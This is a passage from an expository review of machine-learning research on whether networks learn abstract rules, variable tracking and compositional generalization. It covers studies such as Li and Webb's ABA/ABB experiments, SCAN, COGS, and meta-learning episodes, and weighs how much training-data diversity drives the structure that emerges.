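Language models trained on ordinary text follow much shorter chains of variables than the small transformer does. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested 13 of them in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* and found that they reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The researchers then trained a small adjustment to one layer of Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, leaving its original weights unchanged. This raised its accuracy on chains of 24 lines from 15.5%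 to 99%. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must have carried the information between lines.

Jin and colleagues repeated this with earlier versions of a model called OLMo, saved during its training. With the adjustment, the model could follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of training and 23.7 lines after 336 billion, but without it the model always stayed below two. Training on text therefore developed machinery for following long chains that the model hardly used for this task without the adjustment. This machinery seems to go beyond what the data required, but it may have helped the model predict other kinds of text.

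### The missing comparison

Wu and colleagues write in a summary for the general public that networks can "spontaneously develop" structured operations. But they write in an appendix on how they generated the programs that their choices effectively force the network to track variables. The second description fits the experiment better, since they designed the distractors to make shortcuts fail.

Training the same network on programs where the shortcut always works would test whether the structure depends on that pressure. For example, if all 16 assignments belonged to a single chain starting on line 1, every variable would have the same value, and the network could answer every query by copying the first number.

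The researchers don't report such a comparison. They mention early trials with fewer distractors, shorter chains or evenly chosen variables, in which networks could solve the task through surface patterns without tracking variables. This suggests the structure did need pressure from the training data, but they don't give accuracy figures for these trials or describe what the networks' vectors contained.

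*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison with a different lookup task. For example, a model might read that there is a red circle and a green triangle, that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and then have to answer which item is red. A 12-layer transformer learned to answer perfectly for up to eight shapes, relying almost entirely on their positions in the text. With more than eight shapes, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

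The researchers then replaced the descriptions with images, where position was no longer a reliable guide, and the network began to match colors and shapes by their content. It continued to do so when text returned, and its accuracy on the longer texts rose to 69.5%. In this experiment, the network kept using the shortcut while it worked and changed its method when the data made the shortcut fail. It is less clear whether the new method would have lasted on text alone, because a fifth of the examples still used images after text returned.

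## Abstract patterns learned from more and less varied data

It is easier to compare data that allow a shortcut with data that don't when the task is simpler than following variables through programs. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that depends only on which items repeat. In the pattern ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp" and "coin hat coin", followed by "fish door". The next word should be "fish", because both examples follow ABA. The real prompts used random tokens, so the tokens' meanings didn't help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, got 95% of the prompts right.

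These patterns come from psychology. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played 7-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then tested them with new syllables. The infants listened about 40% longer when the new syllables broke the pattern. A simple recurrent network learned the familiar syllables but failed with the new ones. Marcus and colleagues concluded that the infants must have learned a rule about variables, such as "the third item equals the first", because statistics about familiar syllables can't help with new ones (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019, *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*).

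### From tokens to variables and back

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head in Llama that together work much like such a rule. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the second "lamp" attend to the earlier item that matches it, but they copy back mostly that item's position in the example rather than the word itself. The vector at the second "lamp" then records that this item matches the first one, which makes it an A.

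At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend back to the last item of each example and predict that the next item will also be an A. Retrieval heads in the later layers use this prediction to find the A of the unfinished example and copy "fish".

To find the first two kinds, the researchers compared prompts containing examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both examples end in "lamp", which repeats the first item in one and the second item in the other. The researchers copied each head's output from one prompt to the other and measured how far the answer shifted from "fish" towards "door". Since the final token was the same in both examples, any shift had to come from its role. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing heads with small effects from the same layers brought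 it to zero only when almost no heads were left.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contain some information about the tokens. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on another set with no tokens in common. Part of each vector therefore represents the pattern in the same way whatever the tokens are. All three kinds of head were present in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Four older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

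The heads may also depend on how a prompt presents a pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce "function vectors", which represent the task a prompt demonstrates. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that, for relations such as opposites, the function vector from open-ended prompts was almost at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts. Adding the "opposite" vector from French prompts to an English prompt made Llama more likely to produce French words, and adding the one from multiple-choice prompts made it more likely to produce an opening bracket. Other heads represented the relation more consistently across formats but had less influence on the answer.

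Llama's training data are too large and mixed for us to tell what produced these heads, but smaller networks can learn similar ones. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Harma, 2025) found that two layers were enough for a network to learn an abstract template.

### Training on a small version of the task

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to control how varied the data were. Each prompt had five tokens, as in "lamp river lamp fish door", and the network had to predict the sixth. The four different tokens were chosen at random for each prompt, and the two rules were equally common. The main network used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

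This network learned three symbol abstraction heads, all in its first layer, but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, it stored "fish" and "door" in separate parts of the vector at the last position. Over several layers, it then rotated the correct word into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that a network would have to be trained on more varied rules to learn the missing heads.

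To compare networks, they measured how well one particular edit worked. They averaged the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get m_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get m_B. Both sets used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should reflect only the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector h at the third token to

h − m_A + m_B

and they did this at every layer. If "lamp river lamp fish door" now leads to "door", the answer has flipped to the one that ABB would give. For ABB prompts they made the opposite change. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which this happens.

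They varied the data in four ways and generally measured the flip rate when a network's accuracy first reached 95%:

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
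| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

More varied data was associated with a higher flip rate in all four results, but some of these results are weaker evidence than others. Networks trained on only 200 examples memorized them and failed on new prompts. The new prompts came from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and 200 examples can contain at most 800 of them, so most of the tokens in the test were unfamiliar. A network that can't solve the task under one rule is unlikely to give the right answer for the other, so the low flip rate adds little to the fact that these networks didn't generalize.

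The comparison between two and ten rules also changed the length of the patterns. The two rules were the usual three-token patterns, but the ten rules were five-token patterns, such as ABCBA and AABBA. The longer patterns might have raised the flip rate even with only two rules.

Two of the figures also seem to conflict. The networks with no tied tokens had a flip rate of 98%, and the appendix gives their vocabulary as 100 tokens. In the vocabulary experiment, networks with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5%. The first group had 5 million training prompts and the second had 2 million, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers may also have measured the flip rate at different points in training, which could matter because the rate rises late at this vocabulary size.

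### When the tokens give the answer away

The experiment with tied tokens is the most direct test of whether structure appears without the training data forcing it. When all tokens are tied, half of them occur only as A and half only as B, so the network never needs to compare tokens. If the third token is one that occurs only as A, the answer is "fish", the first of the two remaining tokens. Otherwise it is "door". This shortcut works on every training prompt, so the network can get all the training answers right without learning the abstract rule.

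With 100 tokens, networks trained on fully tied data learned the shortcut. Their accuracy on familiar data was near the maximum, but they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always filled role A now filled role B. Networks trained on untied tokens passed the same test.

The near-zero flip rate for fully tied tokens may only repeat this result, because Li and Webb measured it on prompts with reversed roles. A network that follows the shortcut already answers those prompts wrongly, so the edit has no right answer to flip. The edit might have worked on ordinary prompts, since a network following the shortcut must also record whether the third token is an A or a B.

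Networks with larger vocabularies passed the test with reversed roles even after training on fully tied tokens. They had learned to compare tokens although the shortcut was still right on every training prompt, which is evidence of structure that the data did not strictly require. This is probably because the shortcut requires one fact per token, or 10,000 facts for a vocabulary of 10,000, while a single comparison works for all of them. Similarly, the evidence for reusable codes in language models was weakest in tasks with few possible pairs.

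So the networks learned one of two solutions that were equally accurate on the training data, depending on how much the shortcut required them to memorize. Their success with reversed roles is evidence about their behavior, but it doesn't show how their vectors represent the rule.

### A symbolic mechanism that arrives late

With small vocabularies and untied tokens, the flip rate was low when the networks first solved the task. When accuracy first reached 95%, it was 0% with 50 tokens and 5% with 100. Li and Webb kept training, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply in both cases. In the 12-layer network with 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many training steps as solving the task had. A low flip rate early in training therefore doesn't prove that a network will never learn the mechanism.

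Li and Webb compare this to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. Here, though, the networks already did well on new prompts before the flip rate rose. But with a small vocabulary, the test prompts are new only in how they pair three-token examples with the last two tokens. With 50 tokens there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples, and each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. A network could have learned a table of which examples follow which rule. With 500 tokens there are about 499,000 possible examples, and each appears only about four times, which makes a table much less useful.

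Such a table would explain the early phase better than Li and Webb's description. They say the early solution uses first-order statistics, meaning facts about individual tokens. But when every token is equally likely to be an A or a B, individual tokens carry no information about the rule, so the network must at least have learned which combinations of tokens go with which rule.

Alternatively, the network may have compared tokens all along, but at a different position. For example, it could have copied all three tokens of the example to the last position and compared them there. The edit changes only the vector at the third token, so it might not have affected such a network. The late rise would then mean that the network changed where it compares tokens, not that it first learned an abstract rule at that point. Testing the early networks on unseen three-token examples would help distinguish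 these explanations.

Li and Webb didn't use weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so it cannot have pushed the networks from one solution to the other. They did use dropout, randomly setting 10% of activations to zero during training. Dropout favors solutions that still work when parts of the network are missing, and they report no runs without it, so it remains a possible cause.

The late mechanism appeared without any change in the data, but training was still pushing the network to improve on the task. A network with 95% accuracy can lower its loss by correcting its remaining errors, and one that gets every prompt right can lower it further by assigning a higher probability to the right answers.

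Li and Webb report a late rise only for the two smallest vocabularies with untied tokens. At 100 tokens, accuracy and flip rate on reversed prompts are both lower when more tokens are tied, and they report no late recovery for fully tied tokens. Extra training eventually produced the mechanism when the alternative was probably a table of thousands of combinations, but not, at least within these runs, when the alternative was a list of 100 tokens that never failed.

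A much smaller network, with two layers and about 530,000 parameters, skipped the early phase. It took longer to learn the 50-token task, but its flip rate was already 96% by the time it solved the task. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. That isn't certain, because 530,000 parameters could probably store a table of 4,900 examples. Having only two layers also gives the network fewer places to make the comparison, which might force it to use the third token from the start of training.

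### Taking the transformer apart

Transformers process every position with the same weights, keep queries and keys separate from values, and compare tokens by dot products. These features could make abstract rules easier to learn. Li and Webb removed them one at a time, using 10,000 untied tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own weights outside the attention layers, and when one matrix served for queries, keys and values. It fell to about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product.

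They then removed attention altogether by training a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which took all the token vectors side by side and passed them through four blocks of ordinary layers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. As more tokens became tied, its flip rate fell in the same way as the transformer's. With 10,000 tokens, it also passed the test with reversed roles at every level of tying. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms.

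The result shows that attention isn't necessary, but the MLP has other features that help. Like the MLPs in the list experiments, it uses the same token vectors at every position and gives each position its own slot. It also chooses its output by comparing the last slot with those token vectors, so once it has learned the rule, it only has to put the right token's vector in that slot.

The flip test is also easier for the MLP to pass. In a transformer, the edit changes one position, so a flip suggests the network uses information about the rule at the third token. The MLP's first layers mix the positions, leaving no separate vector for each, so Li and Webb added the average difference to its entire hidden vector at every block. That edit can cause a flip wherever the network stores the rule, so a flip rate of 100% in the MLP is weaker evidence of a symbol attached to the third token. Li and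 Webb say they don't yet know how the MLP implements the rule.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about architecture. It proves that ordinary MLPs cannot generalize patterns like these to symbols absent from training, however much data they get. Suppose an MLP has learned to tell pairs such as AA from pairs such as AB, and then receives CC and CD for the first time. Each symbol in each position has its own input weights, and training has never used the weights for C or D. Nothing in these weights links C in the first position to C in the second, so the network has no basis for treating CC differently from CD.

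The two results are compatible. Li and Webb mostly tested new combinations of familiar tokens, while Marcus and colleagues tested infants on syllables they hadn't heard in the experiment. Li and Webb's MLP also uses the same token vectors at every position, which provides the link that the MLPs in the proof lack.

For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that training can produce rules that extend to unseen symbols. Their theorem covers a simplified case, a very wide one-layer transformer that learns only its last layer and outputs a number. With probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a term that quickly becomes negligible, its error is at most

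C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of examples, C is a constant, and ρ measures how evenly the data use many different symbols. If each prompt uses four tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, and every token is used equally often, ρ is V/4, which is 25 for a vocabulary of 100 and 2,500 for one of 10,000. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so the guarantee requires data that are both plentiful and varied. The theorem doesn't predict where the flip rate should rise, but it supports treating diversity and quantity separately.

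### Tying names to attributes

Li and Webb repeated some of the experiments with a second task, in which a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should lead to "tall". The real prompts again used arbitrary tokens. They looked for the kind of binding label that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. To measure it, they took the average vector from questions about the first pair and swapped it with the average from questions about the second.

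The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. Five tokens allow at most 800 different prompts, so a network could easily memorize them all. A transformer and an MLP both reached 100% with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens.

Tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%. The drop is harder to explain here than in the first task, because knowing that "Bob" is always a name and "tall" is always an attribute doesn't reveal that they belong together. Ordinary language has similar ties, and language models still learn binding labels from it. If Li and Webb measured this flip rate on prompts with reversed roles, as they did in the first task, the drop may mean that the network still uses labels, but they transfer poorly to tokens in unfamiliar roles.

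With only two pairs, the test also can't distinguish a label from a position. The edit might change "the pair with the second label" or "the second pair". Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed more complicated prompts to tell these apart in language models.

### What a flipped answer can and can't show

An edit can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input flips the decision, as expected, but only by switching on a hidden unit that stays off for every natural input of either class. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly think the edit had revealed how the network works.

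The problem also occurs in real experiments. Grant and colleagues repeated Feng and Steinhardt's edits of binding labels and found that the edited vectors differed from those the model normally produces. The original conclusion may still be right, but flipped answers alone are weaker evidence for it. Li and Webb's edit may be especially prone to this problem because it adds a new difference at every layer. The residual stream carries each change forward, so the total shift can become much larger than the natural one. For the main transformer, however, Li and Webb also have evidence from attention patterns and from copying the outputs of individual heads between prompts.

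The edit adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can also miss a rule that the network represents in a more complicated way. More complicated edits can make a network appear to have a rule it hasn't learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, this worked almost perfectly even for networks with random weights. A simple edit is therefore a stricter test, but a low flip rate from it is weaker evidence that a network has no abstract rule.

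Even a genuine flip doesn't show that the network has separate symbols for A and B. In the two-rule task, the third token plays A exactly when the rule is ABA, which is also exactly when it differs from the second token. A network that only detected immediate repetitions would therefore get every answer right and could have a flip rate of 100%. Marcus and colleagues recognized this problem, so they ran another experiment with AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition. Li and Webb's five-token patterns require more than a single repetition detector, but the edit there also only distinguishes between patterns that differ in their last token.

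### How far three tokens go

A language of thought needs variables, which are symbols that can take any content, and tasks with ABA and ABB patterns test for something like this. Both patterns contain two different items and one repeat, so a learner can't distinguish them by how varied their items are, a shortcut known from animal psychology. But these tasks don't require building an ABA pattern into a larger one, so the experiments are much more informative about the variables in a language of thought than about its grammar.

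Every prompt in the training data also gives the network practice at inferring a rule from an example and applying it to other tokens. Griffiths and colleagues note that training on many small learning problems, known as meta-learning, makes even small networks better at inferring and combining rules. Ordinary text contains such problems too, but much less often.

The original evidence from infants has become less secure. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months on the ABA and ABB patterns in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence that the infants' listening times did not depend on whether new syllables followed the familiar pattern. Infants may still learn such rules under other conditions, and an earlier review of many studies had found a small average effect. But Marcus and colleagues had presented the task as something that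 infants could do and ordinary networks could not, and it is now uncertain whether infants can learn it from two minutes of syllables, while networks can learn it from sufficiently varied data.

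## Combinations held out of training

Li and Webb mostly let every token appear in every role. Keeping a familiar word out of some positions during training, then testing whether the network can handle it there, is harder. Someone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice" without hearing it first. But if "jump twice" never occurs in training, a network that treats "jump" as an exception gets the same training loss as one that has learned a general rule for "twice".

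### A verb on its own

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran this test with SCAN, the command-translation task that Soulos and colleagues later used. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, including these:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump thrice | jump, jump, jump |
| turn left twice | turn left, turn left |
| jump around right | turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump |

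Commands can also join two parts with "and" or "after". The rules have no exceptions, so the training data are perfectly systematic.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of a recurrent network. When they chose the training commands at random, the networks did very well. After training on 80% of the commands, the best version got 99.8% of the rest right, and even 4% of the commands was enough for about 93%. But the test commands contained little that was new. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every part that a test command joined with "and" or "after" had already occurred in training, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to put familiar parts together in new pairs.

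The researchers then trained networks on every command for "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When they restricted "turn left" in the same way, the best network got 90.3%. Networks probably did better on "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so they still practiced using it in longer sequences. The jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump".

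Even though the network succeeded with "turn left", it didn't seem to have learned a rule. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test is arguably unfair, because nothing in the data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. The network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right with eight of these added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a rule for "twice" that applied to any verb should need very few examples to see that "jump" is a verb. The network instead improved gradually, as if it were learning about "jump" one context at a time.

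Later designs didn't solve the problem by themselves. Russin and colleagues report that transformers failed similarly and that convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, failed less badly. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic.

### A noun that was never an object

SCAN has only a few verbs and no nouns. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to English. Their networks translate a sentence into a formula that states its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is roughly

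cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) and eat.agent(x₂, x₁) and eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts give each word's place in the sentence, counting from zero. The formula means that there was an eating event, that a hedgehog did the eating, and that it ate the cake.

Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks on 24,155 examples in which "hedgehog" occurred in a sentence only as a subject. They then tested the networks on sentences where it was an object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The training set included many other nouns in both positions. The test covered 21 kinds of held-out combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary new sentences right, but only 16–35% of the sentences with held-out combinations.

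They divided the gaps into two kinds. In lexical cases such as the hedgehog's, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two haven't occurred together before. In structural cases, the structure itself is new. For instance, the training sentences had phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test used them as subjects. The networks got almost none of the structural cases right. Training with 100 examples of each restricted word instead of one helped with lexical cases. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help.

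Results also varied widely between runs of the same kind of network. Average accuracy on the gaps had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, and accuracy on a single type of gap often varied much more. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples, and all of them handled ordinary sentences almost perfectly. The training data therefore didn't determine how a network would treat "hedgehog" as a grammatical object.

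The low scores probably exaggerate the problem. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the formulas' notation greatly affected accuracy, so some networks may have got the meaning right and only the notation wrong. Kim and Linzen may also have trained their networks too briefly, since they stopped once the loss on ordinary sentences stopped improving. Lake and Baroni later trained an ordinary transformer for 300 passes through the data without stopping early, and it got about 94% of the lexical cases right. Their training differed in other ways too, so its length may not explain the higher score, but Li and Webb's networks also changed long after their accuracy on ordinary prompts had leveled off.

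All these networks were small and learned only from the benchmark's data. Large language models rarely fail in such a piecemeal way. Griffiths and colleagues mention that these models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. But such abilities are hard to trace to particular features of the training data.

### Practice at recombining

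Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, found a remedy that changed the training and left the network alone. They trained a standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes. Each episode is a small artificial language with its own random rules. The network receives some examples and a new instruction, and has to answer the instruction in colors. The language that they kept for the final test included these:

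| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | ? |

"Fep" repeats a color three times, "blicket" alternates two colors, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. So the answer is blue (from "lug") followed by green red green.

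In another episode, "dax" might mean green, or it might be the word that repeats a color, so the network can't store the meaning of "dax" in its weights. It has to work out the meaning from the examples each time and then combine it with the meanings of the other words. During training, the network also had to repeat the answers to the examples, but copying doesn't help with the new instructions.

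Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The network answered 82.4% correctly when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. When an answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. The accuracies are close partly because the researchers had deliberately replaced about a fifth of the training answers with typical human mistakes. The best of ten training runs got every instruction right when the network gave its most likely answer, which is more informative than the close match.

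Two comparisons show that the practice was responsible for the result. A transformer trained in the usual way on the 14 examples of the test language got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs. Another network was trained on the same artificial languages, but only to find the matching example and copy its answer. Log-likelihood measures how well each network predicted people's answers, and numbers closer to zero are better. The copying network scored −1,586, compared with −358 for the full version and −1,927 for random guessing.

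Lake and Baroni applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words such as "jump", "walk" and "left" between episodes. The network's error rate on the "jump" test fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer without this training. On the lexical cases in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the shuffling also changes the test, because it can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice". The network is therefore trained on "jump" in longer commands, though with changing meanings.

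Lake and Baroni's episodes force recombination more explicitly than any earlier case. A language model needs grammar because grammar helps to predict text, and the network that followed variables had to follow them because its shortcut often failed. In the episodes, recombining familiar words is the task itself, and a network that can't do it keeps a high loss. So Lake and Baroni's result is no evidence that a network would learn to recombine words without being forced to. They also compared only the network's answers with people's, so it remains unclear what its vectors contain.

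The skill didn't extend much beyond what the network had practiced. The network failed on all of SCAN's longer action sequences and all the COGS sentences with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its instructions are new.

### Tasks made of modules

Lake and Baroni had to redesign the training to get their result. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether a plain network would learn to recombine parts if it simply trained on enough combinations. They built each task by choosing up to K modules from a set of M. In their main experiments, a module is a grid of weights Θₖ, and a task turns an input x into the output

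y = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here zₖ is the strength of module k, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Ω is a grid of weights that all tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and each chosen module can have one of six strengths, which makes more than 120,000 tasks. A multi-layer perceptron receives x and a description of the task and has to produce y. The researchers test it on tasks it hasn't trained on.

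Plain networks learned to handle these tasks. They generalized better as the number of tasks grew, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, which is surprising because a larger network has more room to memorize its training tasks separately. This result suggests that gradient descent favors the general solution, perhaps because that solution needs far fewer neurons. The researchers got the same results with a different family of tasks, in which a network had to choose the best moves in a grid world with combined goals.

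The descriptions didn't have to make the modules obvious. Redhardt and colleagues compared a plain list of module strengths with several other descriptions, some of which scrambled the list so much that a linear map couldn't recover it. They then tested whether a linear map could recover the strengths from the networks' third layer. These results are for 16 modules with up to three per task. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

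| Task description | Strengths readable from the description | Strengths readable from the third layer | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence in English | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| List with shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When the description consisted only of examples, the network had to infer the modules, and it learned a code that a linear map could read. The researchers prove that if a network gets most tasks right, there must be some way to recover the modules from the description. The proof doesn't require the code to be linearly readable, so its linearity is an empirical finding about what gradient descent tends to learn. The two scores rose and fell together across networks of different sizes, but the researchers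 didn't edit the vectors to test whether the network uses this code.

### Modules that never meet

Networks failed to generalize when a module never occurred in training, because they had no way to learn it. They also failed when every module occurred but the modules fell into separate groups, and modules from different groups never appeared together.

For example, suppose the task network has two hidden units whose outputs are added. Module A sends x to the first unit, so on its own it gives ReLU(x). Module C sends −x to one of the two units, and on its own it gives ReLU(−x) whichever unit it uses. If it uses the first unit, A and C together give ReLU(x − x), which is always zero. If it uses the second, they give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. A learner that has only seen A and C separately can't tell which is right. Redhardt and colleagues prove more generally that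 separate groups leave several answers possible, so no learner could be sure of generalizing correctly.

The "jump" test in SCAN has a similar flaw. "Jump" never occurs with any other word in training, so it could combine with other words in some unusual way without contradicting the data. People would still guess that it works like "walk", because they expect new verbs to behave like familiar ones. The networks lacked this bias, or had it too weakly. Lake and Baroni saw improvement when they added a few longer "jump" commands to training, which fits this explanation because those commands show how the verb combines with other words.

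Networks generalized well when a few modules were especially common, but less well when a few were rare. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize the few tasks that contain a rare module without learning how the module combines with others.

### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about scale. They trained image-recognition networks to name two properties of a picture, such as the color and identity of a handwritten digit. Each property has n possible values, which gives n² combinations, and each value occurs in k of them during training. With three colors, three digits and k = 2, the network trains on six combinations and is tested on the other three.

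In this small setting, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on new ones. For the colored digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to a level worse than guessing among three digits. In each set of pictures, the networks still recognized at least one property fairly well.

A shortcut can explain why a network scores below chance on held-out combinations. If red digits in training are always 1 or 3, a network can use red as evidence against 2. This helps a little on each training picture but leads the network away from the right answer when the test shows a red 2. The shortcut gets less useful as the number of values grows. If each color appears with all but one digit, knowing the color improves a random guess from one in three to one in two with three digits, but only from one in ten to one in nine with ten. Uselis and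 colleagues did find that networks generalized better with more values, even when the number of pictures stayed the same. Networks also did better when trained on more of the possible combinations.

More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. With a training set four times larger, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But the researchers ran this comparison with k = 1, where every color goes with exactly one digit, so the network can identify every training digit from its color alone, however many pictures there are. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether more pictures would help when color doesn't always determine the digit.

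### When the vectors begin to add up

Uselis and colleagues also measured whether the networks' vectors were additive, meaning that the vector for a picture is the sum of one vector for each property:

v(red 3) = v(red) + v(3)

They found that the results fell into three ranges, depending on the share of combinations included in training. Below about 10%, the vectors didn't reliably contain even the separate properties. Between 25% and 75%, linear decoding could recover both properties almost perfectly, and the networks got 60 to 80% of new combinations right. Above 75%, sums of this kind explained more than 80% of the variation in the vectors, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% for most sets of pictures.

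Additive vectors make generalization easy, because a network can calculate one combination from others:

v(blue 1) = v(blue 2) + v(red 1) − v(red 2)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors are exactly additive and those for different properties are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per value is enough to classify all the others correctly. The training combinations must also be linked through shared values. If red and blue occur only with the digits 1 and 2, and green and yellow only with 3 and 4, each value occurs in two combinations, but adding and subtracting the training vectors cannot produce the vector for a red 3. The same problem arises with modules that never occur together in training.

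Networks already trained on large image collections had part of this structure. The researchers took vectors from models such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, and used two combinations per value to estimate a vector for each property. In each set of pictures, the best model could recognize at least one property in new combinations more than 90% of the time, though no model was perfect throughout. Large collections still have many gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, combinations such as "melted apple" occur rarely or not at all.

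### How many combinations are enough

The two sets of experiments agree more than their titles suggest. Redhardt and colleagues succeeded by adding data from new tasks, and therefore new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues tried without success to add more pictures of combinations already in the training data. Both found that networks generalize when each part occurs with enough different partners, and that networks that generalize well store the parts in a linearly readable form. Li and Webb's result that a larger vocabulary helps networks learn abstract patterns is consistent with these findings.

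The studies differ in the share of combinations a network needs. Uselis and colleagues' networks became clearly additive only after training on about three quarters of them, while Redhardt and colleagues sometimes trained theirs on 1% or less. But the share is a poor measure when the totals are so different. In a grid of ten colors and ten digits, a quarter of the combinations pairs each color with only two or three digits. If a network trains on 1% of 120,000 tasks that each use three of 16 modules, each module occurs in more than 200 training tasks. In SCAN, 32 longer commands containing "jump" were enough for 88% accuracy, though they were a tiny share of the possible ones.

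So the number of different contexts each part appears in probably matters more than the share of combinations. The number needed will vary by task, though. An image network also has to discover what colors and shapes are, whereas most of Redhardt and colleagues' descriptions contained the module strengths in some form.

In both cases variety in the training data encouraged the networks to learn structure, so these experiments belong with those where the data favored structure without strictly requiring it. Without that variety, as with one digit per color, the networks learned the shortcut.

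### A table with a missing word

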